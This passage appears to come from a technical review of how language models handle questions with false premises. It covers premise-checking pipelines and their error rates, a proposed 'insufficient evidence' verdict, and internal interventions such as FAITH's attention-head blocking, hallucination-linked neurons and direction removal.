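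|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 2.19 | 5.00 | 4.63 | 4.04 | 4.65 | 4.57 |
| Direct, web search | 2.21 | 5.00 | 4.64 | 4.56 | 4.65 | 4.64 |
| List and check | 3.30 | 3.87 | 3.80 | 4.72 | 3.91 | 4.02 |
| List and check, web search | 3.70 | 3.71 | 3.71 | 4.74 | 4.06 | 4.15 |
| PreWoMe | 4.52 | 3.64 | 3.75 | 4.80 | 4.06 | 4.16 |
| PreWoMe, web search | 4.52 | 3.50 | 3.63 | 4.80 | 4.08 | 4.17 |
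| Question to statement | 4.37 | 3.47 | 3.59 | 4.64 | 4.10 | 4.17 |

Every pipeline corrected more false premises than direct answering did, but each lost more on true-premise questions than it gained overall. On CREPE, the pipelines neither helped nor hurt much. Without passages, they fully corrected 69% to 71% of false premises, compared with 70% for direct answering.

The question-to-statement row probably understates what Wang and Blanco's approach can do. The comparison extracted assumptions from the statement, although Wang and Blanco had found that extracting them from the original question works better. When there were no passages, the comparison also had the model write its own evidence, which had lowered GPT-4o's accuracy in their tests.

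To find the weak step, Wang and colleagues gave the checker presuppositions that had already been extracted correctly. The table shows, in percent, how Gemini judged them without step-by-step reasoning.

| Evidence | Cancer-Myth: false ones rejected | Cancer-Myth: true ones accepted | Syn-QA²: false ones rejected | Syn-QA²: true ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 33 | 92 | 74 |
| Four passages | 95 | 27 | 95 | 68 |
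| All passages | 98 | 25 | 95 | 66 |
| Web search | 96 | 31 | 94 | 76 |

With reasoning turned on, Gemini accepted even fewer true presuppositions from Cancer-Myth, between 13% and 22%. A version of Llama trained for medicine did no better than Gemini, accepting 21% to 33%.

If 13% of questions had a false premise and the checker judged one presupposition per question, only about 17% of Gemini's rejections with web search would be correct on Cancer-Myth and 37% on Syn-QA².

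However, the Cancer-Myth figures may make the checker look worse than it is. One of the researchers wrote out the true presuppositions without checking them medically, because the questions were already labeled "true". In one question, an oncologist has advised a pregnant woman with breast cancer to end her pregnancy. The annotated presupposition is that this "is recommended for breast cancer treatment". That is doubtful as a general claim, and the checker receives it without the details of her case. Gemini still rejected about a quarter of the true presuppositions in Syn-QA², which does not have this problem.

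Part of the trouble may be that the checker in the comparison has to reply either "true" or "false". Suppose someone asks where to buy a Japanese dwarf flying squirrel, and the retrieved article describes the animal's size and how it glides but never mentions sales. The article neither supports nor refutes the premise that someone sells them, but if the checker replies "false", the next prompt states as fact that the premise is false and tells the model to correct it.

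An example that Qin and colleagues present as a success has the same flaw. The question was whether *The Dark Knight* won a prize at the 16th Screen Actors Guild Awards, and the retrieved fact was that it had won one at the 81st Academy Awards. The system flagged a false premise, and the model correctly answered "no". But the fact did not contradict the premise, because a film can win at both ceremonies.

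Missing evidence cannot be the whole explanation, since Gemini also rejected most of the true Cancer-Myth presuppositions when it relied on memory without any passages. Wang and colleagues, citing Wagner's study, suggest that models tend to reject premises. But in Wagner's own premise check, models mostly classified the questions as sound. This tendency seems to depend on the task and the wording.

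### A third verdict

A checker could also reply "not enough evidence". Kim and colleagues worded their replies this way in 2021 because their system had access to only one article and the premise might be verifiable elsewhere. The *CREPE* paper (2022) adds that the presuppositions Kim and colleagues found unverifiable were mostly not false, so the 21% rate from the 2021 study is not a rate of false premises. The test set in *(QA)²* (Kim, Htut and colleagues, 2023) also groups false and unverifiable assumptions together as "questionable".

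*LLMpedia* (2026), a study of encyclopedia articles written by a language model, uses three verdicts to check the articles' claims. The checker may choose "refuted" only if the evidence contradicts the claim, such as by giving a founding date of 1920 when the article gives 1850. If the evidence doesn't address the claim, the verdict must be "insufficient". The paper argues that without this rule, a checker treats missing evidence as refutation and labels too many claims false. This supports the explanation above, but the claims come from articles rather than people's questions. Neither the August 2026 comparison nor Qin and colleagues tested a third verdict on premises.

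Gemini's web-search results on Cancer-Myth allow a rough estimate of what it could achieve, assuming one presupposition per question. If each rejection leads to a full correction, true-premise questions score 1 when the checker rejects them, and the weighted score is about 2.6. If every rejection instead became "I cannot confirm this", which scores 3 on both kinds of question, the weighted score would rise to about 3.5, still far below the 4.63 for direct answering. A third verdict would have to separate refuted premises from unconfirmed ones, and the model would have to answer normally when a premise was only unconfirmed.

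Better evidence might also help. Wang and colleagues note that their small models could search only a limited set of sources and Wikipedia, so the results may underestimate what those models can do. They point to Gemini, which accepted more true premises with web search than with retrieved passages. But compared with no evidence, web search raised Gemini's acceptance of true premises by only two points on Syn-QA² and lowered it slightly on Cancer-Myth.

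The small models' results support the argument better. On Syn-QA², four passages raised the share of true presuppositions that Llama accepted from 23% to 44%, while it still rejected 95% of the false ones. Gemma's acceptance of true presuppositions rose from 9% to 43%, with a similarly small drop in the share of false ones it rejected. In Wang and Blanco's tests on (QA)², where guessing scores 50%, Mistral 7B was right 50.7% of the time without evidence, 52.5% with retrieved sentences and 72.4% with evidence written by people. Llama 3 70B scored 55.4%, 63.3% and 80.5% in the same three conditions. A search system is unlikely to match evidence written for the question, but the gap suggests that much of these models' weakness at checking premises comes from the quality of the retrieved evidence.

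## Blocking attention heads and neurons inside the model

Researchers can also change what a model computes while it answers, without altering the question or the trained parameters. FAITH does this by blocking attention heads. Later methods scale individual neurons or remove patterns from the model's internal state.

### How FAITH finds the heads

Yuan and colleagues looked for attention heads that interfere with recall when a question contains a false fact. To measure recall, they added an unfinished sentence to the question and checked the correct ending's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The Einstein question becomes roughly "Why was Albert Einstein awarded the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1920? According to my knowledge, the object linking from Albert Einstein via 'was awarded' is ___", and the correct ending is the 1921 prize.

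They first traced which words in the question influenced the ending. For each layer of the model, they multiplied every attention weight A, which sets how much one word draws on another, by the effect that a small change in the weight would have on the model's error L. They then added up the results over all the heads h in the layer:

S = |Σₕ Aₕ × ∂L/∂Aₕ|

In the early layers, most of the influence came from the false object, here the words naming the 1920 prize, and this influence was stronger in cases where the model hallucinated. In the middle layers the influence shifted to the subject, Einstein, and in the last layers it returned to the false object. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the false object disturbs recall early on. To find the heads responsible, they ran the model three times for each head:

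1. In the original run, the model processes the question with the false year. The researchers store the output of every head and the score of the correct ending, P(O).
2. In the masked run, they replace the false year with a placeholder such as "XX" and store every head's output again.
3. In the replacement run, the model processes the original question, but one head receives its output from the masked run. The researchers hold all the other heads at their original outputs, so that only this head changes. The correct ending now scores P′(O).

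The head's influence is the difference between the two scores:

E = P′(O) − P(O)

Suppose the 1921 prize scores 6.0 in the original run and 6.8 in the replacement run (these numbers are invented). Then E is 0.8, which means the head was lowering the score of the correct answer when it processed the false year.

Yuan and colleagues calculated E for every head on every question and selected the heads that most often exceeded a threshold. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the most influential heads were mainly in the first half of the layers. Two that they examined closely drew almost entirely on neighboring words. Such a head could pass on the false date without connecting it to Einstein, which would explain the disturbance, but two heads are weak evidence for a general mechanism.

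When the model answers a question, FAITH sets the output of the selected heads to zero at the words of the false object. Those heads work normally at all other words, including "Albert Einstein", and the other heads can still carry information about the 1920 prize. Yuan and colleagues blocked 5 heads in the 7-billion-parameter model and 15 or 20 in the 13-billion-parameter one, roughly 0.5% to 1.25% of the total.

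### Results on Llama-2

One set of test questions contained false prizes, and the other contained false film release dates. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the true prize or date. Yuan and colleagues compared FAITH with three general methods for making models more truthful. ITI shifts the output of certain heads in a direction associated with true statements. DoLa chooses each word by comparing the predictions of different layers. RepE gives the model two contrasting prompts and uses the difference between the resulting internal states to steer its answer.

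| Method | Prize, 7B | Prize, 13B | Movie, 7B | Movie, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 14.4 | 4.8 | 46.5 | 24.3 |
| ITI | 23.2 | 5.8 | 39.8 | 37.5 |
| DoLa | 20.7 | 11.5 | 51.5 | 30.2 |
| RepE | 20.9 | 23.6 | 44.7 | 33.6 |
| FAITH | 38.6 | 24.3 | 77.7 | 59.0 |

FAITH had the highest average in all four columns, but RepE came within a point of it on Prize with the larger model. The choice of heads matters, since blocking randomly chosen heads left the Movie scores almost unchanged, at 46.2% for the smaller model and 23.9% for the larger one.

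The gains varied with the wording of the question. When asked why a film came out in a false year, the larger model gave the true year in 52% of answers without FAITH and 82% with it. When asked about the main characters of "the [false year] film", it gave the true year in 0.8% of answers without FAITH and 23.8% with it. The second wording mentions the date only in passing, and a model can name the characters correctly without mentioning any year.

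Heads found on one set of questions also worked on the other, at least in the smaller model. Blocking heads found on Prize questions gave 76.6% to 77.4% on Movie in that model, about the same as blocking heads found on Movie itself. In the larger model, the result depended on which of four Prize wordings the researchers used to find the heads. Heads from three of the wordings gave 38% to 43% on Movie, and heads from the fourth gave 63%, compared with 59.0% for Movie's own heads. The first three sets of heads did little for the two Movie wordings that mention the year in passing, where the model gave the true year in at most 12% of answers.

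### What FAITH needs to know

These results cover two sizes of a 2023 model, on questions generated from eight templates about facts the model could already state. The scoring checks only whether the true object appears in the answer. An answer that mentions 1921 but still accepts the false premise would pass, while one that rejects the premise without giving the correct year would fail.

Yuan and colleagues report no test on questions with true premises. If someone asked about the 1921 prize, FAITH would block the heads at words that are correct. This may be harmless, but the model may need those words, for instance to tell apart two films with the same title.

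FAITH also requires the false words in a question to be identified before it can block anything. The templates identify these words, but a user's question does not. A premise check would have to find them first, and a system that had found them could simply tell the model which words are false. The internal signals that Wagner found more reliable than a model's own verdict would not locate the false words, because they classify the question as a whole.

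Yuan and colleagues suggest that uncertainty could reveal when a model is hallucinating. They had the model answer each question several times and computed an uncertainty score that counts all the correct answers as one group and each incorrect answer separately. For the larger model, the score separated hallucinated from correct answers well, at over 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, computing it requires knowing the correct answer, and the two scores that don't require this were far less effective.

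### The August 2026 retest

Wang and colleagues tested FAITH on their four small models. The table gives the percentage of false premises that each model ignored or reinforced, first with direct answering and then with FAITH, both without retrieved passages.

| Test set | Gemma 4 E4B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer-Myth | 94 → 95 | 94 → 95 | 95 → 97 | 90 → 91 |
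| (QA)² | 47 → 48 | 46 → 46 | 56 → 55 | 50 → 53 |
| Syn-QA² | 32 → 34 | 33 → 24 | 21 → 18 | 18 → 19 |
| CREPE | 48 → 48 | 69 → 69 | 65 → 61 | 55 → 57 |

The only changes of more than four points were on Syn-QA², where Llama accepted 24% of false premises instead of 33% but also rejected 40% of true-premise questions instead of 31%. Its weighted score, calculated from the reported percentages, fell from 3.48 to 3.12. Syn-QA² consists of altered Wikidata facts, much like the questions FAITH was designed for, so a working version of it should have done well there.

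This may not have been a fair test of FAITH. Wang and colleagues write that they disabled "the heads reported" for the Movie questions because Yuan and colleagues had shown that heads transfer between tasks. But Yuan and colleagues showed transfer between sets of questions within the same model. Wang and colleagues describe no new search for heads in their four models, none of which is a Llama-2 model.

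If Wang and colleagues reused the positions from Llama-2, they were probably blocking essentially arbitrary heads. Heads develop their roles independently in each model during training, so the 23rd head in the second layer of Llama-2 has no special relation to the head with the same number in Qwen. The retest showed almost no change, which is what one would then expect from Yuan and colleagues' own result with random heads. If Wang and colleagues instead located new heads in each model, the retest is strong evidence that FAITH does not carry over to newer models and less uniform questions.

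The paper also does not specify the words at which the heads were disabled. Many questions in CREPE and Cancer-Myth have no single false name or date to target. For example, the false premise that power plants store current is spread over the whole statement.

### Neurons linked to hallucination

Other researchers have intervened on neurons, which are smaller than attention heads and sit in the parts of each layer that process every word separately. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons whose activity predicts whether an answer is a hallucination.

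They had each model answer trivia questions ten times and kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. GPT-4o marked the words in each response that contained the actual answer. For each neuron, the researchers measured how much it contributed to its layer's output at those words:

contribution = (size of the neuron's own output) / (size of the layer's total output)

Gao and colleagues then trained a simple classifier that used these contributions to recognize the answer words in wrong responses. The training penalized the classifier for every neuron it relied on, so most neurons got a weight of zero. They call the neurons with positive weights H-neurons. In the six models they tested, H-neurons made up 1 to 35 of every 100,000 neurons.

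On new trivia questions, the classifier distinguished right from wrong answers with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for a classifier using the same number of random neurons. It also worked on questions about things that do not exist, such as an invented medicine, in every model except Llama-3.1-8B, where its accuracy was only 43.1%.

Gao and colleagues tested whether the neurons influence behavior by multiplying the neurons' activity by a factor α between 0 and 3, where 0 switches them off. On FalseQA, the models generally accepted more false premises as α rose, though some models' acceptance dipped at intermediate values. Higher values also tended to make models repeat false information from the prompt, abandon correct answers when challenged and comply with harmful requests. Gao and colleagues therefore think the neurons promote compliance in general rather than store particular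 errors.

The effect seems too small to be a practical fix. Averaged over the four kinds of behavior, compliance rose with a slope of about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of α, switching the neurons off entirely would reduce compliance by only two or three points. The FalseQA test measured only whether models accept false premises, so it does not show whether a less compliant model would also reject more true premises. Gao and colleagues write that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough for effective control.

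Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. The neurons they found again predicted hallucinations, but the selection was partly arbitrary. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma across three sets of questions, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons that the classifier had left out. When several neurons carry nearly the same signal, a classifier that is penalized for each neuron it uses will tend to pick one and drop the rest. Repeating the selection on resampled data produced sets of neurons that overlapped by only 45% to 69%.

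When Cavus and colleagues switched off nine selected neurons in Gemma, its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. The drop was statistically significant, but switching off random neurons from the same layers gave 48.2%, so more than half of the drop may not have depended on which neurons they chose. They also counted refusals as errors when selecting the neurons. If they graded this test the same way, replacing wrong answers with refusals would not have raised the model's accuracy.

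These results suggest that suppressing H-neurons may reduce accuracy on ordinary questions. They do not contradict the FalseQA finding, since Cavus and colleagues did not test false premises. The researchers also did not check whether the model's other abilities declined, and they selected fewer neurons than Gao and colleagues did, which may have weakened the effect.

### Removing a direction

An intervention can also target a pattern spread over many neurons. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, did this for wrong answers that a prompt attributes to a "verified source". They compared a model's average internal state with and without such a note. The difference gives a direction v, scaled to length 1, and they removed the part of each internal state h that lies along it:

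h′ = h − (h · v)v

This lowered agreement with the wrong answer by about 65 to 80 percentage points in Qwen3.5, GPT-OSS and OLMo-3.1. These models are much newer than Llama-2, so internal interventions can have large effects in newer models too. Removing a similar direction, fitted to both right and wrong endorsements, also reduced agreement with wrong sources in four of the five model families tested, but had no effect in Gemma-4. Small tests of general knowledge (300 questions) and mathematics (200 questions) detected no loss of accuracy.

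Kumar and Chopra did not test false-premise questions, and their results give some reason to doubt that removing the same direction would help. In Qwen3.5, removing the direction for sources reduced agreement with a wrong answer by 69.6 points when a source endorsed it, but by only 16.8 points when a user claiming expertise did. A false premise usually comes from a user who takes it for granted without endorsing it, so it may need a separate direction. Making a model less deferential to sources could also make retrieval less effective, because retrieval depends on the model accepting correct evidence.
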